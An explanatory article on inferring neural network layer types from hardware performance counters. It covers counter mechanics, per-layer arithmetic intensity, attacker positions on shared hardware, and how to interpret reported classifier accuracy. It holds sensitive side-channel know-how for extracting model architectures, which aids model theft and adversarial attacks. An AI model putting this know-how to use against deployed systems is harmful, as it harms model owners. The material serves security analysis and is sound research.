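# Inferring neural network layer types from hardware performance counters: methods, accuracy and limits on shared devices

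## Layers, performance counters and the observer

Hardware performance counters are registers in a processor or graphics processor (GPU) that count low-level events, such as completed instructions, cache misses or branches. Chip makers added them to help programmers debug and speed up software. Designers build neural networks from a small set of operations, called layers. These operations use the hardware differently, so the counts from a running network carry information about which operation it is performing. An attacker who can see the counts may therefore learn part of a design that its owner meant to keep secret. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, meaning that information escapes through how a computation runs rather than through its output.

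In *Inferring DNN layer-types through a Hardware Performance Counters based Side Channel Attack*, Kumar, Teja R and Panda (2021) tried to identify the type of each layer in a neural network from counts of cache accesses, cache misses, branch instructions and total instructions. They had no prior knowledge of the network.

### What the layers compute

A trained network is a function with many stored parameters, most of them weights. Inference means running that function on a new input, such as an image, represented as an array of numbers. The first layer turns this array into another, which becomes the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces an output such as a probability for each category. Six types of layer matter here.

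- A convolutional layer slides a small filter over its input and, at each position, multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For one filter $w$ and an input $x$ with several channels $c$ (red, green and blue, for instance), the output at position $(i,j)$ is $\sum_{c,u,v} w_{c,u,v}\,x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$, and the layer reuses the same weights at every position.
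- A fully connected layer computes $y = Wx + b$, so every output depends on every input through a weight of its own.
- A pooling layer shrinks its input by replacing each small window of numbers with their maximum or their average. It has no weights.
- An activation layer applies a simple function to each number separately. The commonest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.
- A normalisation layer rescales numbers by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and shift.
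- An attention layer lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. It derives three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from its input and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the width of the keys in $K$ and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one.

Convolution and pooling layers are typical of networks that process images, and attention layers are typical of language models. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's architecture as its layers, their types and dimensions, and the pattern of connections between them, which may include branches and "skip" connections that carry an array past several layers.

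### How a counter is set up and read

A modern processor can recognise hundreds of events but has only a handful of registers to count them in. According to Das, Werner and colleagues in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (2019), Intel processors of the time had three fixed counters per core, for instructions and two kinds of clock cycle, and four programmable ones that software could assign to other events. Intel's event list for its older second-generation Core processors also gives four programmable counters, or eight with Hyperthreading (two threads sharing one core) switched off. *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* (2018) reports that the usual Linux tool could observe at most six to eight hardware events in parallel on most systems.

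Code running with the operating system's privileges chooses which event a counter counts by writing to a control register. An ordinary program can then read the running count. On Linux, a program requests an event through the *perf_event_open(2)* system call. The call offers generic events, including cycles, completed instructions, cache references and misses, and branches and mispredicted branches, as well as "raw" events specific to one processor model. According to its manual page, "cache references" usually means accesses to the last-level cache, but this may vary with the processor. Das and colleagues distinguish architectural events (instructions, branches, cycles), which keep their meaning from one processor design to the next, from non-architectural ones, such as cache and branch-prediction events, which do not. Two of the four events in the abstract of Kumar and colleagues, cache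 accesses and cache misses, are non-architectural.

An observer can collect counter values by counting or by sampling. In counting, the observer reads the register at the start and end of an interval and subtracts. An interval that spans a whole inference combines all the layers into one total, while repeated readings at short intervals produce a series in which successive layers can show up as successive stretches. In sampling, in the strict sense, the observer sets a threshold, and each time the count passes it, the processor interrupts the program so that software can record the other counters. Das and colleagues give an example in which the system records cycles, arithmetic instructions, calls and returns every 512,000 completed instructions. Sampling therefore spaces readings by work done rather than by time, so a layer that spends most of its time waiting for memory fills many timed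 readings but few samples. GPU documentation, however, often uses "sampling" to mean reading a counter at fixed time intervals.

An observer who wants more events than there are registers can make them take turns, which is called counter multiplexing. The operating system reports how long each event was enabled and how long it actually held a register, and the observer scales up:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{count} \times \frac{\text{time enabled}}{\text{time running}}$$

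If an event held a register for a quarter of the interval and the register reached 3 million, the estimate for the whole interval is 12 million. This method is sound when events arrive at a steady rate, but a network that passes from a convolution to a pooling layer partway through the interval breaks that assumption. Linux lets a program group events so that either all of them get registers at the same time or none do. Ratios within a group are meaningful because all its events are counted over the same instructions.

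Finally, the hardware does not record which program caused an event. Das and colleagues stress that counts for a single process exist only because software saves and restores the registers at every context switch, when the operating system switches the processor from one program to another. Without this step, a register's count combines events from different programs.

### From layers to library calls and GPU kernels

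Programmers define a network as layers in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, but no processor has an instruction for "convolution". The framework calls libraries for most of the heavy computation.

On a CPU, the central routine is general matrix multiplication (GEMM). A fully connected layer is already a matrix multiplication. A convolution becomes one if the software copies each patch of the input under the filter into a row of a matrix. This matrix has one row for every output position, and with 3×3 filters over 64 channels, each row has 576 entries. The filters form the columns of the second matrix. The sizes of the matrices therefore correspond to the dimensions of the layer. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) worked out how layer dimensions map to the number of GEMM calls and their arguments, and tested an attack on two families of image networks, VGG and ResNet, running on the OpenBLAS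 and Intel MKL libraries. These libraries cut the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache and loop over the tiles, so the number of passes through each loop also depends on the layer's dimensions.

On a GPU, the unit of work is the kernel, a function that the program launches on the device and many threads execute at once. Anwar and colleagues explain that on NVIDIA hardware, the cuBLAS library handles matrix multiplications in fully connected layers, cuDNN handles convolutions, and activations run as element-wise kernels. The library picks a kernel for each case, so a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution may use different kernels. A layer may need one kernel or several, and compilers can also merge operations from several layers into a single kernel, an optimisation called operator fusion.

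Anwar and colleagues profiled ten inferences each of GoogLeNet, an image network, and RoBERTa, a language model, on a Tesla T4 GPU. In GoogLeNet, a convolution kernel took 31.87% of the GPU time and a matrix-multiplication kernel took 14.43%, with 190 calls each. In RoBERTa, two matrix-multiplication kernels took 29.67% and 15.11%, with 720 and 240 calls, and copying data to the GPU took almost half the time. The two RoBERTa kernels were therefore called 72 and 24 times per inference. Anwar and colleagues give the model's size as about 355 million parameters, and the version of RoBERTa with that size has 24 identical blocks. This suggests that call totals can reflect a network's depth even without the order of the calls.

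The same profile shows why kernel names can't simply be read as layer types. GoogLeNet uses only one fully connected layer at inference, but it launched a matrix-multiplication kernel 19 times per inference. Most of those launches must have come from other layers, very likely its many 1×1 convolutions, which are effectively matrix multiplications. Anwar and colleagues nevertheless treat matrix-multiplication kernels as a sign of fully connected layers, and state as a general observation that each combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel. The same type of layer can also run on different kernels. In InceptionV3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, kernels based on the Fourier transform took 39.36% of the execution time, whereas GoogLeNet used a different algorithm for its convolutions.

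GPUs also have counters, and NVIDIA's profiling interface offers quantities including instruction counts, memory loads and stores, cache hits and misses, and branches. NVIDIA's *CUDA Profiler Users Guide* defines an event as a single counter value collected while a kernel runs, and a metric as a figure calculated from one or more events. The hardware again limits how many counters can run together. NVIDIA's *Performance Counters* page explains that the profiler covers them all by replaying the work in several passes, which slows collection and risks attributing work wrongly across passes. An observer can use replay only if they can make the program run again.

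Profilers report results as either a kernel trace or an aggregate profile. A kernel trace lists measurements for each kernel in time order. The simplest kind, which NVIDIA's *Tutorial* builds as a first exercise, contains only each kernel's name and duration. An aggregate profile gives totals, averages, minimums and maximums for each kind of kernel over a whole run, but not the order in which the kernels ran.

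### Where the observer stands

Published attacks differ most in what the attacker is able to measure, and there are three positions to keep apart.

In the first position, which *InferNet* assumes, the observer runs the victim's program under a profiler. Anwar and colleagues' attacker has the model as an executable file, a machine with a GPU and access to the profiler, but no administrator rights. They collected twenty profiles for each architecture on each GPU, each covering ten inferences on blank inputs. This attacker can repeat the run as often as needed, keep other programs off the machine, and see kernel names alongside the measurements. Such access is realistic when a company ships a model inside a product. It is much less realistic for a model behind a web service, where the customer sends inputs and gets outputs but never has the program. Anwar and colleagues motivate their work partly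 with public clouds, though they acknowledge that the access they assume is not universal there.

The second observer reads the counters for someone else's process, or for a whole processor or machine, while the victim controls the program being run. In *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, an evaluator sees only the hardware events of the computing environment while a user has an image classified. Linux can supply counts for the calling program, for one other process or for everything on a given CPU, but it checks permissions for the last two. This observer gets real counts of the victim's work, with no labels or markers to show where one layer stops and the next begins. A machine-wide count also includes events from everything else running on the machine.

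The third observer shares hardware with the victim but can read only their own program's counters, which show interference from the victim. If the victim's layer fills a shared cache, it evicts the observer's data and the observer's cache misses go up. If the two programs take turns on a GPU, the victim's activity changes how long the observer's kernels take. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes one such attack, Leaky DNN, which recovered architectural details from delays at context switches on a shared GPU. The attacker in *Cache Telepathy* also shares hardware with the victim, but uses the shared cache rather than performance counters to detect when the victim executes particular library functions.

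A classifier that works from the first position has been trained on clean, labelled measurements of the victim's kernels. An observer in the third position cannot count the victim's work directly and can only measure its effect on a program of their own. Accuracy reported from the first position is therefore closer to an upper bound on what the third could achieve than to an estimate of it, even if both papers describe using GPU counters to study neural networks.

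### Four goals

Observers' goals differ as much as their positions. The most modest goal is to identify the layer type, which means determining whether a stretch of measurements came from a convolution, a pooling layer or something else. Kumar and colleagues take on this task.

Recovering a layer sequence means identifying every layer's type in the right order, which also requires finding the boundaries between layers. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* treats this as a separate problem, for networks optimised by the TVM compiler. Operator fusion makes it harder to match kernels to layers, so the method first predicts which operations the GPU trace contains, then predicts the layer sequence. Even small per-layer error rates compound over a long sequence. If a classifier labels each layer correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent,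 it gets all the layers of a 50-layer network right with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At 99% per layer, the probability is about 60%.

Layer sizes are the numbers that describe a layer of a given type: the number of filters, their width and the number of outputs. *Cache Telepathy* maps GEMM calls back to dimensions to recover these sizes.

The fourth goal, closed-set identification, is to determine which architecture from a known list is running. Anwar and colleagues used a list of 90 and, by their own comparison, earlier work that framed the task this way used between 5 and 20. The goal looks the most ambitious because a correct match lets the attacker look up the whole design, including the types, order and sizes of its layers. It is in one respect the easiest because the attacker only has to choose from the list. But the method will always misidentify a network that its owner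 designed from scratch, since it can only return a listed architecture. High accuracy on this task does not mean that anyone has reconstructed a design layer by layer.

### Why the design is secret, and what it is worth to an attacker

A network's architecture largely determines its accuracy and speed. *Cache Telepathy* notes that companies often keep architectures confidential and that obtaining one has commercial value. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a competitive model as the product of collecting and labelling data and of designing, tuning and training the network, and they put the training cost of the largest language models at over $100 million. Most of that money goes to weights and data rather than the architecture, which for many deployed systems is not new. Anwar and colleagues note that developers now commonly take a public pre-trained network, add a few layers and train it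 further on their own data. The secret is then which public network they started from. Learning this can be valuable to an attacker, who can download the same network with its weights.

An attacker can use knowledge of a model's architecture to help copy the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks in which the attacker sends many queries to a model, records the answers and trains a substitute to imitate them. An attacker who knows the architecture doesn't have to guess what kind of substitute to train.

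The other use is crafting adversarial inputs, which contain small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make mistakes. An attacker can prepare them on a substitute model and then try them on the real one, where they tend to work better if the two models have similar designs. Kumar and colleagues say that their extracted models help with this.

Identifying a layer's type does not reveal its weights. The final layer of a VGG network, for example, takes 4,096 numbers and produces 1,000, so it has about 4.1 million weights. The label "fully connected" reveals neither the values of those weights nor the layer's input and output sizes. Mohammadi and colleagues treat architecture, parameters and inputs as separate targets. Their survey includes an attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered the weights of convolutional layers on a GPU, but it used the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Some studies use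 performance counters to infer properties of the input. *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* does this for image classifiers. *Shape and Substance* (2026) does it for models that take both images and text, using an unprivileged process on the same machine to infer properties of the image from execution time and cache activity. Their results show that counts can depend on the data as well as on the layer, which adds noise when identifying layer types.

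## Why layer types leave different counts

Layer types differ in how much arithmetic they do for each number they fetch from memory. A convolution reuses its few weights at every position, while a fully connected layer working on a single input uses each of its weights only once. Arithmetic intensity expresses this difference as a ratio. Berkeley Lab defines it as floating-point operations divided by the bytes moved to or from main memory (DRAM):

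$$I = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

By convention, a multiply-add, the step that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, counts as two operations.

### Operations and bytes for each layer type

The table below gives the number of operations each layer type needs and the minimum data it must move. $B$ is the batch size, the number of inputs the network processes together. The convolution has $K \times K$ filters, $C_{in}$ input channels, $C_{out}$ output channels and an $H \times W$ input map, padded so that the output has the same height and width. The fully connected layer has $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs. $N$ is the total number of values entering an activation, normalisation or pooling layer, and the pooling windows are $k \times k$ and do not overlap. The attention layer has $n$ positions of width $d$.

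| Layer type | Operations | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | $2BHWK^2C_{in}C_{out}$ | $BHWC_{in} + K^2C_{in}C_{out}$ | $BHWC_{out}$ |
| Fully connected | $2Bmd$ | $Bd + md$ | $Bm$ |
| ReLU activation | $N$ | $N$ | $N$ |
| Max pooling | $(k^2-1)N/k^2$ | $N$ | $N/k^2$ |
| Normalisation | $cN$ | $N$, plus a few parameters | $N$ |
| Attention | $4Bn^2d$ | $3Bnd$ | $Bnd$ |

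Each output of a convolution is a sum of $K^2C_{in}$ products, and there are $HWC_{out}$ outputs per image, which gives the first row. For normalisation, $c$ is 2 if the layer uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training, because the software can reduce the step to one multiplication and one addition. It is larger if the layer computes them from its input. The attention row leaves out the softmax and assumes that the table of scores $QK^{\top}$ is never written to memory.

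All the formulas make the simplifying assumption that each number moves between memory and the processor exactly once. They also show that the gap between the two heaviest layer types arises because a convolution uses each weight $BHW$ times and a fully connected layer uses it $B$ times.

### A worked example

With a batch size of 1, a 3×3 convolution from 64 to 64 channels on a 56×56 map computes 64 outputs at each of 3,136 positions. Each output needs 9 × 64 = 576 multiply-adds, so the layer performs 115.6 million multiply-adds, or 231.2 million operations. It reads 200,704 inputs and 36,864 weights and writes 200,704 outputs, which comes to 1.75 MB at four bytes per 32-bit number. Its arithmetic intensity is about 132 operations per byte.

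A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 16.8 million multiply-adds, about a seventh as many. But it reads 16.8 million weights, so it moves 67.1 MB, 38 times as much as the convolution, and its intensity is about 0.5. VGG-16 contains a layer of this shape and a 3×3 convolution from 64 to 64 channels on a larger map, according to the layer list in a Stanford (2021) lecture.

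| Layer | Operations | Read | Written | Operations per byte | 64-byte cache lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 231.2 million | 0.95 MB | 0.80 MB | 132 | 27,392 |
| Fully connected | 33.6 million | 67.13 MB | 0.016 MB | 0.50 | 1,049,088 |
| ReLU on the 56×56 map | 0.20 million | 0.80 MB | 0.80 MB | 0.125 | 25,088 |
| 2×2 max pooling on the same map | 0.15 million | 0.80 MB | 0.20 MB | 0.15 | 15,680 |

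The last column matters because caches move data in whole lines, typically of 64 bytes on a CPU, and each line holds 16 of these numbers. Cache-miss counters therefore count lines. If a program uses only one number from a line, the whole line still moves, and the traffic exceeds the minimum in the table. Counters on GPUs can work the same way. AMD's GPU documentation page *System Speed-of-Light* explains that the figure for second-level cache bandwidth includes the full line even when a program requests a single value.

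Published figures agree with this arithmetic. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives an intensity of 1 for a fully connected layer with one input in the batch and 0.25 for ReLU. These are twice the values above because the guide uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the bytes. It gives 2.25 for max pooling with a 3×3 window that moves one position at a time. Neighbouring windows then overlap, so the layer compares each number up to nine times. The intensity of pooling therefore depends on the size of the window and how far it moves.

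### What each counter separates

The arithmetic suggests what each of the four events that Kumar and colleagues counted should contribute, and what an observer gains by also measuring memory traffic and elapsed cycles.

A count of completed instructions separates the layers that multiply matrices from those that don't. With 512-bit vector instructions, which handle 16 numbers each, the convolution needs at least 7.2 million multiply-add instructions and the fully connected layer about 1 million. The ReLU needs about 12,500 comparisons, plus loads, stores and loop control. But the count also grows with layer size, so a large fully connected layer can match a small convolution. *DeepCloak* (2018), a study of disguising programs from classifiers that read performance counters, adds that the total does not directly reveal what type of instruction ran.

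Counters for floating-point instructions help distinguish some layer types. Czaja, Gallus and colleagues (2020) used them in *Applying the Roofline Model for Deep Learning performance optimizations* to measure individual layers in Intel's oneDNN library on a Xeon processor. They checked that the counter goes up by two for each fused multiply-add instruction. They also found that it does not count data movement or maximum operations, so they could not use it to measure the work of max pooling or ReLU. An observer who only wants to label layers can still use a floating-point count near zero to tell max pooling from average pooling, which adds its inputs.

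Branches mostly come from loops. A well-tuned matrix routine does many vector multiply-adds before it jumps back to the top of its loop, while a simple loop over an array may do one load, one comparison and one store. Branches should therefore make up a smaller share of instructions in convolution and fully connected layers than in pooling and activation layers. The size of the difference depends on the code, since a ReLU written as an "if" statement branches on every number, but one written with a vector maximum instruction branches only to repeat the loop. *DeepCloak* notes that the number of branches stays constant for a given execution path, whether or not the program takes each branch, which makes the count more repeatable than most other counts.

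Cache accesses and misses are most useful together. In the example convolution, each input value away from the edges contributes to 576 multiply-adds (nine filter positions for each of 64 filters), so nearly all accesses should find their data already in a cache. The fully connected layer reads a million cache lines of weights, each only once. Misses per access or per instruction therefore separate convolution from fully connected layers at batch size 1, which instruction counts alone cannot do. ReLU and pooling also stream through their data once, so their misses per instruction can resemble those of a fully connected layer.

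Hardware prefetchers make these differences harder to see. They detect regular access patterns and fetch cache lines before the program requests them, and a fully connected layer reads its weights in a long, regular sequence. When Czaja and colleagues estimated memory traffic from last-level cache misses, the result was much lower than they expected. After they turned off the hardware prefetcher, the estimate was still too low for the library's more complex routines, because the library also issues prefetch instructions. They eventually used the memory controller's counters, which include traffic from the whole machine.

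Where an observer can measure memory reads and writes separately, they distinguish layers that look alike on the other counters. ReLU writes as much as it reads. The 2×2 pooling layer writes a quarter of what it reads, although its intensity is almost the same as ReLU's. The fully connected layer reads about 4,000 bytes for every byte it writes. A layer that adds two arrays, as at the end of a skip connection, reads two numbers for each one it writes. The measured ratios differ somewhat on a CPU, because many processors fetch a cache line from memory before writing to it. On those processors, a ReLU that stores its result in a new array reads twice as much as it writes. Normalisation and ReLU have almost the same memory traffic, so only the number of operations per value distinguishes them.

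Elapsed cycles depend on which resource runs out first. A processor can overlap arithmetic with data transfer, so if it performs at most $P$ operations and moves at most $\beta$ bytes per cycle,

$$\text{cycles} \geq \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{P},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\beta}\right)$$

Berkeley Lab puts the typical ratio $P/\beta$ at 5 to 10 operations per byte. Suppose a processor can perform 32 operations and move 4 bytes per cycle. The convolution needs 7.2 million cycles for its arithmetic and only 0.4 million for its data. The fully connected layer needs 1 million cycles for arithmetic and 16.8 million for data, so it takes more than twice as long as the convolution to do a seventh of the arithmetic. Cycles per instruction are therefore much higher for the fully connected layer than for the convolution.

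Measurements show the same split. In *Neural Network Inference on Mobile SoCs*, Wang, Pathania and Mitra (2019) ran the image network AlexNet on an Arm phone processor and calculated arithmetic intensity from a counter of second-level cache refills. They found that arithmetic limited the convolutions and memory limited the fully connected layers. Czaja and colleagues measured direct convolutions on one core of their Xeon at 49% and 87% of peak arithmetic speed, depending on the data's memory layout. Average pooling reached 0.35% to 15%, and GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU, reached 9% to 18%.

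### Shared matrix routines and batch size

The contrast between convolution and fully connected layers is the strongest in the example, but it depends on batch size 1 and on the shapes of the layers. Both types often run through the same matrix-multiplication routine. In that routine, the example convolution multiplies a 64×576 matrix by a 576×3,136 matrix, while the fully connected layer multiplies a single row of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096×4,096 matrix. The instructions in the inner loop can be identical, with only the matrix shapes differing. *Tensor Core Performance*, an NVIDIA presentation on its GPUs, lists intensities from 1 to over 10,000 for convolutions with 16-bit numbers. This range includes the values for fully connected layers of every common size.

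Batching raises the arithmetic intensity of the fully connected layer far more than that of the convolution. With 32 inputs, the fully connected layer does 32 times the arithmetic but still reads its weights once, so its traffic rises only from 67.1 to 68.2 MB and its intensity rises from 0.5 to about 16. The convolution already reuses its weights thousands of times, so the same batch raises its intensity only from 132 to 144. With about 300 inputs, the fully connected layer also reaches 132, and arithmetic intensity no longer separates the two.

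For example, Czaja and colleagues ran a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs at a batch size of 256, for which the formulas give an intensity of about 97. The layer reached 71% to 75% of peak arithmetic speed, between the figures for their two direct convolutions. A classifier trained on single-image runs might well mistake it for a convolution.

Batching can also help distinguish layer types. According to *Cache Telepathy*, a fully connected layer handles the whole batch in one matrix multiplication, while a convolution commonly performs one multiplication per input. An observer who can count calls to the matrix routine could therefore tell the two apart, at least with libraries that work this way. Total instruction and cache-miss counts do not reveal the number of calls.

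### Transformers

In a transformer, the attention-based design behind current language models, most of the weights belong to fully connected layers. In each attention block, three of these layers produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the input, and a fourth follows the attention step. In the original design, the four weight matrices have the same shape, so multiplying by each one requires the same arithmetic and moves the same amount of data. Counters may therefore show that a matrix multiplication ran, but not which of the four it was.

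The same layer also leaves different counts at different moments. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, a phase called prefill. When it writes its answer, it generates one token at a time, which is called decode. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerfBench*, give the intensity of a linear layer that handles $L$ tokens at once, with $b$ bytes per number:

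$$I = \frac{2mdL}{b\,(md + dL + mL)}$$

This is the fully connected formula with tokens in place of the batch. For the 4096-to-4096 layer in 32-bit numbers, one token gives 0.5 operations per byte and a 512-token prompt gives about 205, more than the example convolution. Lau and colleagues put Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, at 51 operations per byte on chat requests and 2,366 on the long prompts of coding agents. The balance point of the H100 GPU they used is 295, so longer prompts would shift the same layers from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts decoding one token at a time at roughly one to two operations per byte and says that serving many users together raises this figure.

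Attention itself is no easier to identify. With 512 positions of width 64, the formula in the table gives 128 operations per byte, close to the convolution's figure. If the program instead writes its scores to memory, reads them back for the softmax, and then writes and reads the softmax result, the figure falls to 14. During decode, attention compares one new token with the stored keys and values of all earlier ones. It does $4nd$ operations and reads $2nd$ numbers, so its intensity in 32-bit numbers is 0.5, the same as a fully connected layer's. An observer who follows the run for long enough has another clue, because only the attention layer's traffic grows with every token.

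### Data that stays in the cache

The formulas assume that each layer fetches its input from memory. But the previous layer has just produced that input, so if the cache is large enough, it still holds the data. MLModelScope's *GPU Kernel Information Aggregated by Layer* gives counter readings for every layer of a DenseNet, a type of image network, on a GPU. Three consecutive layers show how far the readings can differ from the formulas' predictions.

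| Layer | Operations counted | Bytes read from memory | Bytes written to memory | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 952,320 | 3,072 | 427 | 272 |
| ReLU | 301,056 | 0 | 384 | 784 |
| 3×3 convolution | 105,996,288 | 331,776 | 488,448 | 129 |

The counts fit the 161-layer version of DenseNet, in which these layers work on 192 channels of a 28×28 map and the convolution reduces the channels to 48. The formulas predict that the ReLU will read 602,112 bytes and write the same number. In the measurements, it read nothing and wrote almost nothing, and its intensity was six times that of the convolution, so an observer relying on intensity alone would mistake each layer for the other.

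The amounts read from memory reflect the size of the layers' parameters. The convolution has 82,944 weights, which occupy 331,776 bytes, the amount it read. Batch normalisation keeps four numbers for each of 192 channels, which at 4 bytes each occupy 3,072 bytes. When activations stay in the cache, reads from memory can therefore approximate the size of a layer's weights, and a layer that reads nothing probably has none. Writes are harder to interpret. The convolution wrote more than three times the 150,528 bytes its output occupies, presumably because it also pushed out data that earlier layers had left in the cache.

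Caching does not always reverse the order. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, it raised the intensity of every major AlexNet layer above the value calculated from the code, but the fully connected layers stayed memory-limited because their weights were too large for the cache. Czaja and colleagues ran the same fully connected code with cold caches, which they had cleared, and with warm caches filled by earlier runs. The warm runs produced much less memory traffic. A layer's miss count can therefore depend on what ran before it.

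### Different code for the same layer

Libraries also choose among several ways of computing a layer. The formula gives 130 million operations for the DenseNet convolution above, but the GPU counted 106 million. The library probably used a method such as Winograd's, which needs fewer multiplications for the same result. On the Xeon, Czaja and colleagues' Winograd convolution ran at 32% of peak arithmetic speed and still finished in about half the time of the slower direct version. A classifier trained on direct convolutions would be less likely to recognize it as a convolution because of its low rate of arithmetic.

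The arrangement of data has similar effects. When Czaja and colleagues forced GELU to run on a three-channel image in a layout meant for blocks of channels, the library padded the array with extra channels, which quadrupled memory use and doubled the operations. Average pooling used over 40 times more of the processor's arithmetic capacity with vectorised code than with a simple implementation, though its arithmetic intensity hardly changed. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) reports that one matrix-vector multiplication on an older Xeon caused 19.3 million first-level cache misses with plain code and 2.64 million with code that worked through the matrix in tiles. This sevenfold difference between two programs computing the same thing is as large as many of the differences between layer types.

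Layers of the same type can leave different counts even when they use the same library. *Proximu$* (2020) characterised the convolutions of ResNet-50 on a CPU and found that the first convolution used the first-level cache poorly, which increased its data movement there by 69%. That layer performed 50 multiply-adds per cycle out of a possible 128. The first layer of an image network is unusual because its input has only three channels.

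Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, tested how much layer types still differ on a real GPU, an NVIDIA K40. They recorded each kernel's duration, how much data it read and wrote, and the ratio of its input to its output. ReLU layers missed the cache on more than 98% of reads, the opposite of the DenseNet readings, perhaps because the cache was smaller or the batches were larger. Kernels from batch normalisation, ReLU and some convolutions had similar features. A classifier that used only the features of individual kernels mislabelled about 30% of them, and it did worse on networks with more complex connections.

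## Experiments with CPU counters

In the abstract of a paper presented at a conference in Bangalore in October 2021, Kumar and colleagues report that their classifier identifies layer types on CPUs with "above 90%" accuracy. That implies an error rate below 10%, compared with the 30% that Hu and colleagues found for single GPU kernels. Kumar and colleagues recorded counter readings while networks ran, filtered out noise, corrected for some layer types supplying many more readings than others, and used machine-learning algorithms to infer the layer types. They say they developed a new attack because earlier ones needed prior knowledge of the victim's network, lacked generality or recovered only part of the design.

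The abstract reports only that one result. It doesn't identify the processor, software framework, network or classifier, break the result down by layer type, or specify whether the 90% is a share of counter readings or of whole layers. These details matter because a 90% score can be excellent or worthless depending on the data.

### Uneven classes

An observer who reads the counters at fixed intervals gets more readings from slow layers than from fast ones. Suppose the observer reads the counters every 50,000 cycles on the example processor from the previous section, which performs 32 operations and moves 4 bytes per cycle. The 3×3 convolution lasts 7.2 million cycles and gives 144 readings, while a ReLU on its output gives 8 and a 2×2 pooling layer gives 5. There is one layer of each type, but 92% of the readings come from the convolution, so a program that ignored the counters and always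 answered "convolution" would label 92% of them correctly.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average, over the layer types, of the share of each type that the classifier labels correctly. For $K$ types,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correctly labelled samples of type } k}{\text{all samples of type } k}$$

The table below applies both measures to an invented data set in which 85% of samples come from convolutions.

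| Layer type | Share of samples | Correct if the answer is always "convolution" | Correct with a real classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| Fully connected | 10% | 0% | 65% |
| Pooling | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| **Accuracy** | | 85% | 90% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | 33% | 73% |

The classifier in the last column is 90% accurate overall, although it misclassifies more than a third of the fully connected and pooling samples.

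Researchers who use counters to detect malware have more experience testing such classifiers, and they face the same problem. In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a data set in which one class makes up 80% of the samples, so any model that scores below 80% on that class does worse than a guess based on the proportions alone. They avoided the problem by using 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs.

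A neural network doesn't contain equal amounts of each layer type, so researchers have to correct the data afterwards. They can discard some of the convolution readings, duplicate readings from rare types, generate artificial readings that lie between real ones, or penalize the classifier more for mistakes on rare types. Kumar and colleagues say they removed the imbalance, but they don't explain in the abstract how or at what stage. The stage affects what their accuracy means. If they balanced only the training data, the test data kept its natural proportions, and a classifier that always answered "convolution" may still have scored well. If they balanced the test data too, guessing would score 33% with three types, and 90% would be a strong result. If researchers duplicate rare readings before they divide the data into training and test sets, copies of the same reading can end up in both,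 and the classifier can score well on rare types by memorizing them.

### From readings to a layer sequence

Even a classifier that is 90% accurate on every layer type is unlikely to recover a whole design. If errors are independent, its chance of labelling a 50-layer sequence completely correctly is 0.5%, as calculated earlier. The chance is higher for shorter networks, but still low. VGG-16 has 21 layers without the activations (13 convolutional, 5 pooling and 3 fully connected), so the chance of labelling them all correctly is $0.9^{21}$, or 11%, with about two mistakes on average. To have an even chance of getting all 50 layers of the larger network right, the classifier would need to be 98.6% accurate on each one.

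Low accuracy on rare layer types disproportionately reduces the chance of identifying a whole network correctly. If the invented classifier in the table had the same success rates on whole layers, its chance of identifying every layer of VGG-16 would be $0.95^{13} \times 0.65^{3} \times 0.6^{5}$, or about 1%. A classifier with 90% accuracy on every type would be about ten times as likely to succeed, though both are 90% accurate on the table's mix of samples.

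This arithmetic assumes one prediction per layer. If the 90% refers to single readings, an observer can do better by taking a majority vote over the readings from each layer. With nine readings and independent errors, the vote would be wrong for fewer than one in a thousand layers. But readings from the same layer come from the same code working on arrays of the same size, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If a classifier was not trained on convolutions computed by Winograd's method, it may mislabel every reading from such a layer, and the majority vote would then be wrong too.

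The observer also has to know where each layer starts and ends before taking a vote. Without those boundaries, a single reading mislabeled "pooling" in the middle of a long convolution makes it look like two convolutions with a pooling layer between them. A classifier that is 90% accurate on readings could therefore produce a much better or much worse layer sequence than the calculation above suggests.

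### Random splits and unseen networks

Researchers test a classifier on data kept out of its training. The simplest method is to pool all the readings and set aside a random fraction, say a fifth. With counter data this makes the test too easy, because successive readings from one layer are nearly identical and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set. Even if researchers keep each run within one set, the training set still contains other runs of the same network.

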